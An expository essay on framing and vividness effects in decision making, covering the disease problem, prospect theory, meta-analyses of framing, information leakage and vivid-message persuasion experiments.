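# Whether vivid presentation of information shifts the preferences people form

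## Facts, descriptions and preferences

People who receive the same facts in different words sometimes end up wanting different things. Psychologists have run experiments on this for about half a century, mostly in studies of persuasion, advertising and medical decisions. Philosophers have asked a related question, whether a preference formed on a striking description reflects what a person wants any better than one formed on a dry description. The subject matters to anyone who describes an option that someone else must decide on, including surgeons and the AI systems that now relay medical facts.

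Suppose a patient with a worn knee has to choose between an operation and a course of exercises. She might read a leaflet that gives the operation's results as a statistic: of 100 people who have it, 70 have less pain a year later, 25 notice no change and 5 are worse off. She might instead read an account by a woman among the 70, who describes the four months before she could manage stairs and the morning she first walked to the shops. Or her surgeon might tell her that her knee is a rusted hinge and that he proposes to fit a new one. None of these descriptions is false. If 100 patients received each version, and more of them wanted the operation after the story than after the statistic, what could explain the difference?

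The woman's account adds a fact missing from the leaflet, the four months. It may also help a patient understand what "less pain" means on an ordinary day. The hinge comparison suggests a part that a competent mechanic can replace, and it leaves out the five people who end up worse. A patient may also simply like the woman, or dislike the thought of rust inside her leg. Distinguishing these explanations requires some terms.

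### What people want, believe and do

A preference is a ranking of options by what a person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives the basic form as "agent A prefers X to Y", in which an agent evaluates one thing against another.

Persuasion researchers mainly study attitudes, which are evaluations of one thing, rather than preferences. In *Attitudes*, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021) adopt Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken's definition of an attitude as a tendency to evaluate an entity with some degree of favour or disfavour. If a patient rates the operation 5 out of 7 and the exercises 6, and a moving story raises her rating of the operation to 5.5, her attitude to the operation has changed, but she still prefers the exercises.

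A belief is the probability a person assigns to an object having some attribute, such as an operation relieving pain. Outside evidence can settle at least some beliefs. Anyone who checks will find that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, whereas attitudes such as tastes in politics, art or consumer goods vary from person to person. The distinction is slightly blurred because people agree closely about who is physically attractive, which is also an attitude.

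An intention is a willingness to perform an act, and a choice is the act of taking one option. Some economists have wanted to define preference by choice, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to drop mental states from the theory. The encyclopedia entry illustrates a problem with this definition using a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choice depends on what else is in the bowl, but nobody would conclude that the orange made her fonder of apples. The rival "mentalist" view holds that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. One can ask whether a description changed what somebody wants or merely what she did only if one accepts this view.

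| Term | What a researcher would ask the knee patient |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which do you want more, the operation or the exercises? |
| Attitude | How good or bad is the operation, from 1 to 7? |
| Belief | Of 100 people who have it, how many end up worse off? |
| Intention | How likely are you to book it in the next three months? |
| Choice | Nothing: the researcher records whether she books it |

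Experiments on vivid messages usually measure attitudes and intentions. Blondé and Girandola gathered 43 of them in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), of which 20 measured only attitude, 6 only intention and 17 both. Where a study had no clear attitude measure, they accepted ratings of "judgment" or "agreement" instead. In experiments on reworded statistics, people more often choose between two options, which is closer to a preference, though the options are usually hypothetical.

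How far attitudes carry over into behaviour was once a contentious question in social psychology. In 1934 Richard LaPiere reported travelling across the United States with a young Chinese couple, whom virtually every hotel and restaurant served courteously. When he later wrote to the same establishments asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, almost all the replies were refusals. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, recount this study and the objection that whoever answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. They also describe Allan Wicker's 1969 review, in which correlations between attitude and behaviour rarely exceeded 0.30 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong attitudes. A general attitude towards surgery, for example, predicts a broad pattern of conduct,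 but predicting whether someone will book a particular operation requires asking about booking that operation. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, cite a later meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.52.

People also may not always have existing preferences to shift. One school of psychologists holds that people construct many preferences only when asked for them. If so, there may be no earlier preference to compare with, and the useful comparison is between people who formed their preferences from different descriptions.

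### Frames, figures of speech and vividness

A frame is a way of describing something that emphasizes some of its features over others. Freling et al. (2014) give the example of a food label that reads "80% fat free" or "20% fat". These descriptions are equivalent because anyone can deduce one from the other. Most frames are not equivalent in this way. For example, nobody could work out the 70, the 25 and the 5 from a remark about a hinge. That remark is a figurative description, which uses metaphor or comparison instead of literal statement. The woman's account is what Freling et al. call anecdotal evidence, which reports one specific instance, whereas statistical evidence summarizes many instances numerically.

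The standard definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, writing in 1980. Information is vivid, on their account, to the extent that it is

- emotionally interesting;
- concrete and "imagery-provoking";
- close to the reader in the senses, in time or in space.

They expected such information to hold attention and excite the imagination. The usual word for the dry, abstract version is pallid.

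The texts in Smith and Shaffer (2000), *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, illustrate what these experiments compare. They presented the same health argument in three ways. The pallid text stated that alcohol reduces reaction time and so makes an accident more likely. One vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other said alcohol slowed reactions "to a snail's pace". The whole message also covered smoking and weight gain. Readers rated even the pallid version of it as fairly vivid, at 6.40 out of 9, compared with about 8 for each vivid version.

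Information can meet one part of the definition without meeting the others. The bone-crushing accident is concrete and emotional, while the snail is only concrete. A scan of the patient's own knee is as close to her as information can be, but it may not move her emotionally. Blondé and Girandola counted 12 ways experimenters had made a message vivid, including photographs, concrete words and testimony in place of statistics. A result about "vividness" is therefore a result about one of these methods, and may not apply to the others.

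So far, vividness has been a property of the message, but psychologists also speak of the vividness of a mental image, which varies from person to person. In 1880 Francis Galton asked 100 men to picture their breakfast table and report how bright and well defined the image was, and in 1973 David Marks published a similar questionnaire that has been widely used. The philosopher Amy Kind, in *Imaginative Vividness*, argues that nobody has explained what such questionnaires measure. Respondents interpret "vivid" for themselves, and defining it as "clear" or "lively" leaves those words to be explained. A text can be concrete whether or not she is right, but part of her objection also applies to Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness, because it includes the reader's mental images.

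### Notation

Let F stand for the facts that bear on a decision, and D for the set of true descriptions of F. Write P(d) for the share of people who prefer a given option after receiving description d. The presentation effect of one description relative to another is then

P(d1) − P(d2).

If 74 per cent of patients want the operation after the story and 62 per cent after the statistic, the effect is 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

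A description can belong to D without conveying all of F. If F includes the recovery time, the leaflet and the woman's account are both true descriptions of F, but only readers of the account learn about the four months. Equivalent descriptions are the special case in which readers of either description learn the same facts, at least from its literal content.

The effect is also a net figure, so a story that wins over 20 patients in every 100 and puts off 20 others has an effect of zero. An effect of 12 percentage points means that at least 12 people in 100 would have preferred something else under the other description, and the true number could be much larger.

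### Three routes from a description to a preference

Decision theorists often write the worth of an option as the average worth of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the knee patient values less pain at 10, an operation that changes nothing at −2 (for the wasted weeks) and a worse knee at −20. With the leaflet's figures,

U(operation) = 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−20) = 5.5.

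If the exercises are worth 5 to her, she narrowly prefers the operation. A new description can overturn that ranking in several ways.

A vivid description can convey a further fact. Suppose the woman mentions that for patients of their age, 10 in 100 end up worse and only 65 better. The patient's values don't change, but the operation's expected value drops to 4.0, and she now prefers the exercises. Philosophers call this doxastic preference change, because the preference changes through a change in belief. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may well stop preferring toothpaste that contains it. In Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model, only the probabilities change, and the value of each fully specified outcome stays fixed. The text need not state the further fact, since a listener may infer it from the speaker's choice of words.

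A description can also help someone better understand a fact they already know. The patient could already repeat that 5 in 100 end up worse, but she had not grasped what that would be like for her, with broken sleep and difficulty climbing stairs. Once she does, she values that outcome at −40, and the operation's value falls to 4.5.

The description can instead change what she wants without changing her beliefs or understanding. A photograph of a scar disgusts her, and she begins to feel the same disgust at the thought of a failed operation. She now values that outcome at −40, which lowers the value of the operation to 4.5.

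The arithmetic is the same whether understanding or disgust moves the patient, and so is her choice. Most people would say that a patient who grasped what a bad result involves had learned something, but would hesitate to say so of one who recoiled from a photograph. Much of the philosophical dispute depends on this difference, because it affects whether a description has moved someone towards her informed preference, the one she would have if she knew and fully grasped the relevant facts.

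Not everyone accepts that there are three routes. One objection is that broken sleep and difficult stairs are just more facts, so understanding would be a form of information. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in 1977, arguing that stable preferences and changes in prices and incomes could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. If so, almost no cases would be left for the third route. The encyclopedia entry gives a reason to doubt this, which is that models in which only beliefs change work only under rather strong constraints. For example, a person can tire of her favourite mustard and start to like another without learning anything new about mustard.

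True descriptions can also mislead. A patient who reads about one bad outcome may conclude that bad outcomes are common. Her preference then shifts because her beliefs changed, even though she hasn't learned how common bad outcomes are. An experimenter who records only the change in belief will miss that the description misled her.

To tell whether a description changed people's beliefs, their understanding or what they want, an experimenter has to measure more than their preferences. She needs to ask what they believe about each outcome, including outcomes the text leaves out. She also needs to test their understanding with questions they can't answer by repeating the text, such as what a person whose operation failed could do on an ordinary day. She can also include the missing fact in both descriptions. If the gap in preferences closes, the fact was responsible. If a gap remains between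 groups whose beliefs and understanding match, the most likely explanation is a change in what people want. Because this conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations, it could still be wrong if the groups differ in a belief the experimenter didn't ask about.

Published experiments seldom do this. Smith and Shaffer counted how many arguments their readers could recall, which tests memory more than comprehension. Blondé and Girandola could use recall scores from only 8 of the 37 experiments that measured attitude. They also describe an experiment in which photographs changed both the arguments that came to mind and the judgements people made, but causal modelling showed no link between the two.

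### Reading the experiments

Nearly all of the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different descriptions, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. These chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. With 100 patients in each group, the 12-point gap above has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it could be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the margin is about 6 points.

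When the outcome is a rating or a score, researchers report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Its symbol is also d, so "d =" followed by a number is an effect size, while d1 and d2 are descriptions. Smith and Shaffer's readers recalled an average of 6.46 arguments from the bone-crushing version and 4.17 from the pallid one, with a spread of about 2.4, which gives d = 0.94. By the usual labels, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this is a large effect on memory. But the groups had 15 and 14 people, and the data are compatible with any effect size from about 0.2 to 1.7.

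We can roughly convert d into the presentation effect by assuming that attitudes follow a bell curve and that people want the operation once their attitude passes some threshold. If half of them want it after the pallid text, a vivid text with d = 0.2 raises the share to about 58 per cent, and one with d = 0.5 raises it to about 69 per cent. If only a tenth want it after the pallid text, a vivid text with d = 0.2 adds about 4 percentage points.

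Treatments also change behaviour less than they change intentions. The meta-analysis *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) covers 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. The average change was d = 0.66 for intentions and d = 0.36 for later behaviour.

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and measures how much their results vary. Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis covers 7,575 participants. The effects on attitude range from −0.46, where the vivid message was less persuasive, to 1.82. They estimate that about 74 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments and the rest is due to chance. Because the effects vary so widely, the average is a poor guide to how any one leaflet will perform. The average may also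 be too high, because small experiments that show no effect often go unpublished. Researchers check for this by plotting each effect against the experiment's precision. If the small experiments cluster on the high side, some with low results are probably missing.

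## Choices that change when equivalent wording changes

Equivalent descriptions give the cleanest test of whether presentation changes preferences, because readers of either one learn the same literal facts. In the best-known test, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. One group read about two programmes to combat the disease in terms of lives saved, and another read about them in terms of deaths.

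| | "Saved" wording | Chose it | "Die" wording | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Risky programme | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody | 28% | One chance in three that nobody will die, two in three that all 600 will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so each row of the table describes a single programme. The presentation effect for the certain programme is 72% − 22% = 50 percentage points.

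Either group's answer is reasonable by itself, since both programmes save 200 lives on average and a person could prefer the certainty of saving some people or the chance of saving everyone. But if she cares only about who lives and who dies, she should prefer the same programme whichever wording she reads. Decision theorists use the term description invariance for the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same preferences. Tversky and Kahneman called it "normatively indispensable" in 1986, and most psychologists have since treated framing effects as a standard example of irrationality.

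### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory two years before the disease problem. According to the theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. In the disease problem, the wording sets the reference point. People who read that 200 will be saved start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while those who read that 400 will die start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

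Their 1992 version of the theory gives the value of an outcome x as

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains,

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent and the loss factor are the medians they estimated from their participants' choices. The theory also adjusts probabilities, but the reversal appears without that step:

- Saving 200 for certain is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106, and the gamble is worth ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93.
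- Losing 400 for certain is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439, and the gamble is worth ⅔ × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418.

The certain programme is therefore better in the first wording and worse in the second. The exponent alone produces this reversal. With an exponent of 1, the programmes would tie in both wordings. Without the factor of 2.25, the two losses would be about −195 and −186, and the gamble would still be better. Loss aversion, the tendency of losses to weigh more than equal gains, therefore does not affect which programme is better, though writers often attribute the disease problem to it.

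Some support for the role of reference points comes from animals, which cannot be responding to words. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one or seven pellets of food when they pecked a key. The birds then chose between a key that always gave four pellets and a key that gave two or six with equal probability. Four pellets is a gain for birds expecting one and a loss for those expecting seven, and the starlings' choices shifted as human choices do.

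The theory fits other results less well. It implies that everyone should pick the certain gain and the risky loss, but about a quarter of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents in each group did the opposite, and the theory doesn't explain why. The 1992 version also predicts that the pattern reverses when the probabilities are low, with people gambling on a slim chance of a gain and playing safe against a slim chance of a loss. A 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal. In 2023, Huizenga and colleagues compared four formal models and found that a hybrid of several models best fitted most people's choices.

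### Three types of framing experiment

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth proposed the usual classification of framing effects in 1998. The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where people choose between a certain option and a gamble, and the experimenter describes both options as either gains or losses.

In attribute framing, people judge a single thing after reading one proportion, worded either positively or negatively. Patients are more likely to accept a treatment if they read that 80 per cent of people survive five years than if they read that 20 per cent die within that time. Shoppers prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat". Prospect theory's account of attitudes to risk does not explain the beef result, because shoppers are not choosing between a safe option and a risky one. The traditional explanation is that a positive word brings positive associations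 to mind.

Goal framing concerns the reasons for doing something. A physiotherapist could tell the knee patient that people who do their exercises keep more movement, or that people who skip them lose movement. Both messages recommend exercise, and the experimenter measures which persuades more people.

### How large the effects are

The three types differ greatly in how well their effects have held up. Risky-choice framing has the best evidence. In a 1998 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants, Kühberger found an average effect of d = 0.31. To correct for unpublished failures, Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the data with p-curve, a method that estimates an effect from the distribution of statistically significant results alone. Their estimate was higher, at d = 0.52.

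This is surprising, because correcting for publication bias normally lowers an estimate. Kühberger concludes that framing research has no publication bias. Another possible explanation is that p-curve estimates the average effect only in experiments that reached significance, which is higher than the average across all experiments when effects vary. Steiger and Kühberger's estimates of framing effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the task and design.

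Two large projects avoid most of this difficulty. In the Many Labs project of 2014, laboratories ran the same experiments and pooled all their results, significant or not. They found d = 0.60 for the disease problem. Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers to the same problem from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of 0.61 on a similar scale, Cohen's h, which compares two proportions. The shares in the 1981 experiment give h = 1.05, so the effect is real but the original result was unusually large.

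Across more than 40 studies of problems like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 63 per cent of people chose the certain option when outcomes were described as gains, and 41 per cent chose it when the same outcomes were described as losses, a difference of 22 points. DeKay and colleagues (2022) kept the contrast between gains and losses but replaced human lives with money, animals or crops, used 13 different probabilities, and changed the order and layout of the options. The average effect was about 26 points, roughly half of what Tversky and Kahneman had found.

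These choices are nearly all hypothetical. In one experiment with real money, Kühberger and colleagues found the usual pattern only for larger payoffs. When payoffs were small, people tended to gamble under either wording. Personal characteristics seem to matter little. Studies have found no consistent relation between thinking style and susceptibility to framing, and even skill with numbers makes only a small difference.

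Wording also affects moral judgements. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.50 when different people read the positive and negative versions. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller.

For attribute framing, Kühberger knew of no meta-analysis covering the whole field. A meta-analysis of 25 food studies found a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost none on intentions (d = 0.05), so a shopper who rates beef more highly when it is described as "lean" may be no more likely to plan to buy it. The effect on ratings also shrinks or disappears when people can taste the product.

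Goal framing has the weakest evidence. In meta-analyses, O'Keefe and Jensen found that gain and loss messages differed in persuasiveness by about d = 0.10. A later analysis of 24 randomized trials on cancer found that loss messages somewhat increased screening and other detection behaviour in the short run, but that framing had no effect on attitudes or intentions. There is little support for the advice to frame health messages as losses because losses are more motivating.

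### What a choice of words tells the listener

Description invariance assumes that equivalent descriptions give people the same information. Sher and McKenzie (2008), in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that they often do not. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that 80 per cent of people survive a treatment. The patient can deduce the mortality rate from this, but she also learns that the doctor chose to talk about survival, which she could not deduce from the mortality rate. If doctors tend to talk about survival when a treatment is better than the alternatives, their choice of words is evidence about the treatment. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

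The reasoning is an application of Bayes' rule. Let C be some fact that matters to the choice, such as the treatment being better than the usual one. If speakers use the survival wording more often when C is true, then

P(C | "survival") > P(C | "mortality").

Suppose half of all treatments are better than usual, and doctors use the survival wording for 80 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the rest. A patient should then put the probability that her treatment is better than usual at about 62 per cent if she hears the survival rate and about 29 per cent if she hears the mortality rate. Preferring the treatment when she hears the survival rate is therefore a sensible response to evidence.

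This can explain real framing effects only if speakers do choose their words in this way. Sher and McKenzie tested this by asking people to roll a die six times and describe the outcome. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly loaded the dice so that the rarer colour could come up often. When black came up three times out of six, 83 per cent of people described the result in terms of black if it was the rarer colour on the die, but only 36 per cent did so if it was the more common one. People tended to mention the colour that came up more often than they would have expected.

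Speakers' attitudes also influence which of two equivalent wordings they choose. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, though both teams had the same rate of successful projects. Participants then described the team to a supervisor. Those who had read about the brilliant team were much more likely than the others to give its success rate instead of its failure rate.

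Listeners pick up on speakers' wording habits. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from the first into the second and then set one cup on a marked spot. When asked for "a half-empty cup", people more often chose the cup that had started full. Follow-up questionnaires showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

The most direct evidence that such inferences cause framing effects comes from two experiments by Leong and colleagues in 2017, which McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. One group read that a basketball player had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and those who read "made" rated him as more valuable. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" gave lower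 estimates, which suggests they took the player to be better than average. Each member of a third group saw both percentages, rather than just one, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated the player more highly when that estimate came from someone who had read "made".

In the second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player. They presumably knew how well a typical player shoots, so they didn't need to infer it. The same people showed the usual effect when they judged a medical treatment, so they were not generally immune to framing. Both results fit the first of the three routes from description to preference, in which the description changes what people believe.

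This is a good explanation of why attribute framing effects run in the direction they do, but it doesn't show that their size is reasonable, since that depends on how much a speaker's wording reveals. If a hospital prints survival rates for all its treatments, a patient learns nothing about any one of them from the word "survival". A seller who knows how buyers react can also choose the flattering word for a poor product. The inference is reasonable for someone who doesn't know why the speaker chose those words, but it can still lead her to a false belief.

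Information leakage also doesn't easily explain the disease problem, where the experimenter words both programmes in the same way. For the explanation to work, a speaker's use of "saved" for both would have to suggest that the certain programme in particular was good. Sher and McKenzie looked for such a pattern by showing people full descriptions of both programmes, asking which they preferred, and then having them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. But whichever programme they preferred, most participants described the gamble by giving both the chance that everyone would be saved and the chance that everyone would die. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a listener could infer when a speaker uses "saved" for both programmes.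 McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established a leakage explanation for risky-choice framing.

### Whether the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent

Another defence of the people who answered the disease problem is that they did not read its two versions as equivalent. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people naturally understand "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Someone who says she has £20 for the taxi, for example, may well have more. On this reading, a person might expect the certain programme to save 250 people, which is better than the gamble's average of 200. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, the same person might expect 450 deaths from the certain programme, which is worse than the gamble's average of 400. Someone with these expectations would be right to choose certainty in the first version and the gamble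 in the second.

McKenzie and colleagues doubt that Mandel's reading explains much. People show the same pattern of choices with monetary gambles, and few would take an offer of a certain $500 to mean $500 or more. The reading may therefore explain some answers to the disease problem, but it is unlikely to be the general cause of risky-choice framing effects.

The description of the certain programme is incomplete in another way. It mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the 400 who won't, while the description of the gamble gives both possible results. When Kühberger told people in 1995 that 200 would be saved and 400 would not, the framing effect disappeared. It also disappeared when he left the certain programme's description unchanged and deleted the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved.

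The second result is hard for prospect theory to explain. Saving nobody has a value of zero in the theory, so deleting it should not change anyone's choice. Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed in 1991, explains the result better. According to this theory, people reduce numbers to their gist where they can. The certain programme becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some will be saved or none will", which makes the certain programme look better. Without the "none", the two programmes have the same gist, so neither looks better. In the "die" wording, "some will die" looks worse than "some will die or none will", so people prefer the gamble.

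If the gist explanation is correct, people choose as they do because they have discarded some of the numbers. This explanation is less flattering to them than Mandel's, since a more careful reader would have used all the numbers given.

### Preferences that leave a question open

Two descriptions with the same information might lead a rational person to different choices if she has no settled preference between the options. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this is common, because people's values are often imprecise. Suppose the knee patient cares between two and three times as much about pain relief as about a quick recovery, and can't be more exact. She scores the operation 5 for relief and 5 for recovery, and the exercises 4 and 7.5. If relief counts double, the exercises score higher, at 15.5 to 15. If it counts triple, the operation scores higher, at 20 to 19.5. Her values don't rank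 the two options, so she could choose the operation under one wording and the exercises under another without making a mistake either time.

A drawback of this defence is that if the patient's values leave the decision open, whoever writes the leaflet may make it for her. She couldn't complain that she chose badly, but she might reasonably object that someone else's wording determined her choice.

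McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent choices can also do harm in combination. Suppose a person chooses a guaranteed $240 over a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. She then chooses a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a guaranteed loss of $750. Together, her choices give her a 25 per cent chance of being $240 up and a 75 per cent chance of being $760 down. The opposite choices would have given her the same chances of being $250 up or $750 down, which is $10 better in either case. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people do make such pairs of choices. McKenzie and colleagues reply that such problems may be rare outside the laboratory.

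José Luis Bermúdez (2022) goes further in defending framing effects. He argues in *Rational Framing Effects* that a person can rationally rank one outcome differently under two frames even when she knows it is the same outcome. His main example comes from Aeschylus. Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

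Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. In his view, people always choose between outcomes under some description, and each description brings out different reasons. Someone facing a complicated decision should consider all the reasons, which may require her to look at it through several frames. If she then values the same act differently under each frame, her preferences are rational because they result from careful thought. He finds the same structure in ordinary self-control. A person may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefer having resisted temptation to having the drink.

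Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions refer to the same outcome. Since he can think of that outcome neutrally, he can't escape the inconsistency by saying that his preferences are only about the outcome as described. Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of an outcome. Agamemnon hates one aspect of the sacrifice and feels bound by another, so he must weigh them as a buyer weighs price against quality.

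The second objection seems right if a preference is a ranking of options. Agamemnon has strong reasons on both sides but has not yet ranked sailing above staying, or staying above sailing. Describing the act in two ways helps him see what is at stake, so that part of Bermúdez's argument stands. It does little to justify the choices of participants in the classic experiments, and Bermúdez does not claim that it does. He regards most of their framing effects as irrational because they did not realise that the two descriptions were equivalent. A patient who reads only the survival rate is in the same position as those participants.

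### When people see both wordings

Kahneman later wrote that the people making a decision should judge for themselves whether two versions of a problem differ enough to justify different answers. He and Tversky had reported in 1984, without giving figures, that people who saw their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled. They still wanted to avoid risk in the "saved" version and take it in the "die" version, but they also wanted to be consistent. In 1993, Frisch asked people who had answered the disease problem inconsistently whether they should treat both versions the same, and 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in another agreed that they should.

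McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate how lean some ground beef was under two labels in turn, "85% lean" and "15% fat", and 45 per cent gave two different ratings. The experimenters then showed participants the labels side by side and told them that they differed only in wording. After this, 15 per cent changed a rating, mostly to make the two agree. Participants then read an argument for description invariance and an argument for information leakage, and 2 per cent made a further change. On average, those who had given different ratings thought it slightly reasonable to do so.

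In a similar experiment with the disease problem, 71 per cent chose the certain programme in the "saved" version and 55 per cent chose it in the "die" version. This 16-point gap is smaller than in experiments where each person sees only one version, perhaps because some people remembered their first answer and repeated it. The figures exclude nearly half of the participants, who failed a difficult comprehension question, so those who remain may be unusually attentive readers.

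Kühberger found no framing effect when participants read both how many people the certain programme would save and how many it would not. James Druckman obtained a similar result in 2001 with a certain programme under which "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Reading both figures together seems to reduce the framing effect more than reading the two versions in turn, though it doesn't settle which programme people should prefer.

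Giving both figures may still leave out something the reader needs. The third group in the basketball experiment saw the player's hits and misses, but their opinion of him still depended on what they believed about a typical player. Similarly, a patient who reads that 80 per cent of people survive a treatment and 20 per cent die no longer has to guess anything from the choice of word, but she would need the survival rate of the alternative treatment to judge whether 80 per cent is good.

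## Vivid wording and its effect on attitudes and intentions

Most experiments on vividness test whether a vivid text persuades more people than a pallid one, and psychologists have disagreed about the answer for more than forty years. Such experiments can't test description invariance, because the two texts are seldom equivalent descriptions.

### The prediction and its early tests

Nisbett and Ross predicted in 1980 that vivid text would persuade more, writing that people are "more influenced by vivid, concrete information than by pallid and abstract propositions". They believed that vivid information attracts more attention, that people think about it and rehearse it more, and that it comes to mind more easily later.

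Two years later, Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments and judged the effect to be "weak if existent at all". They attributed the mixed results mainly to the many different ways experimenters had made messages vivid. Some had compared a recording with a printed text, for example, which changes much more than vividness. Smith and Shaffer add that most experimenters never checked whether people found the vivid version more vivid. A weak treatment could explain why an experiment finds no effect, but not why vivid messages sometimes persuade fewer people than pallid ones.

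Belief in the effect persisted after the review. *Beyond the Obvious*, a later article on decision making, still presents the disproportionate weight of vivid information as a finding. One reason may be that vivid messages seem persuasive. In 1988 Taylor and Thompson, with Collins and Wood, reported two experiments in which people judged a vivid message to be more persuasive than a pallid one, although it did not change their attitudes more. The evidence on attitudes is thin. The comparison that Blondé and Girandola later took from this work involved 33 people and gave d = −0.11, with a margin of error of about ±0.67, so it could have missed a medium-sized effect in either direction.

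The result is still a reason to be wary of asking people how persuasive they find a message, as researchers often do. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, an experiment on how debaters restate each other's views, measured attitude by asking people both whether they agreed with a speaker and whether his arguments were persuasive. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, 1,596 people rated 56 messages about preventing COVID-19, and the researchers then tested whether the four top-rated messages changed people's intentions. If Collins and colleagues are right, ratings like these may pick out messages that sound persuasive and miss some that would change people's attitudes or intentions.

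Taylor and Thompson had also suggested that laboratory experiments hide the effect. In ordinary life a message competes with many others for attention, and a vivid one might get more of it, but people in an experiment read whatever the experimenter hands them. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested this idea with recorded messages on two social issues, including one arguing that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats. Some participants heard a message as if by accident and could ignore it, while others were told to listen. When people were free to ignore the message, vividness made it less memorable and less persuasive (d = −0.46 for attitude), although Frey and Eagly had expected vividness to help in this condition. When people were told to listen, vividness made no difference.

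Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful language had interfered with the argument. Their result is evidence against the idea that attention explains vividness effects, at least for messages that people overhear.

### How a vivid message might persuade, or fail to

Nisbett and Ross also relied on ease of recall. People judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The knee patient may remember the woman's struggle with the stairs long after she has forgotten that 5 people in 100 end up worse. If vividness works through recall, its effect should grow with time as people forget the pallid details. Reyes, Thompson and Bower found this pattern in 1980, when vividness had no effect on judgements at first but did after a delay.

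Collins and colleagues found that people remembered vivid information better but were not more persuaded by it. In a study from the doctoral dissertation *The role of imagery in memory for descriptions of behavioral episodes*, people recalled more of the concrete information about someone's behaviour, but the abstract information influenced their impressions more.

In Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis, the effect on attitude was larger by 0.22 for each additional item that an experiment's participants remembered. But only eight experiments contributed to this estimate, and recall was measured as how much people remembered, not how much more they remembered of the vivid version. The data for Smith and Shaffer also appear to combine two different experiments. The recall figure, 4.94 arguments, matches the average across all three groups in their first experiment, where students read about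 smoking, alcohol and weight. The effect on attitude comes from their second experiment, where 288 other students read about terrorist threats. Pairing results this way provides little evidence about whether recall causes persuasion.

Mental imagery is another possible explanation. Before their first experiment, Smith and Shaffer asked 23 people to list the images that each vivid text brought to mind. The version with the bone-crushing accidents and the version with the snail's pace produced about the same number of images, but people listed an average of 2.82 images that supported the health message after the accident version and only 1.00 after the snail version. The accident version improved recall, but the snail version did not (4.18 arguments, compared with 4.17 for the pallid text). Imagery therefore seemed to help memory only when it fitted the argument.

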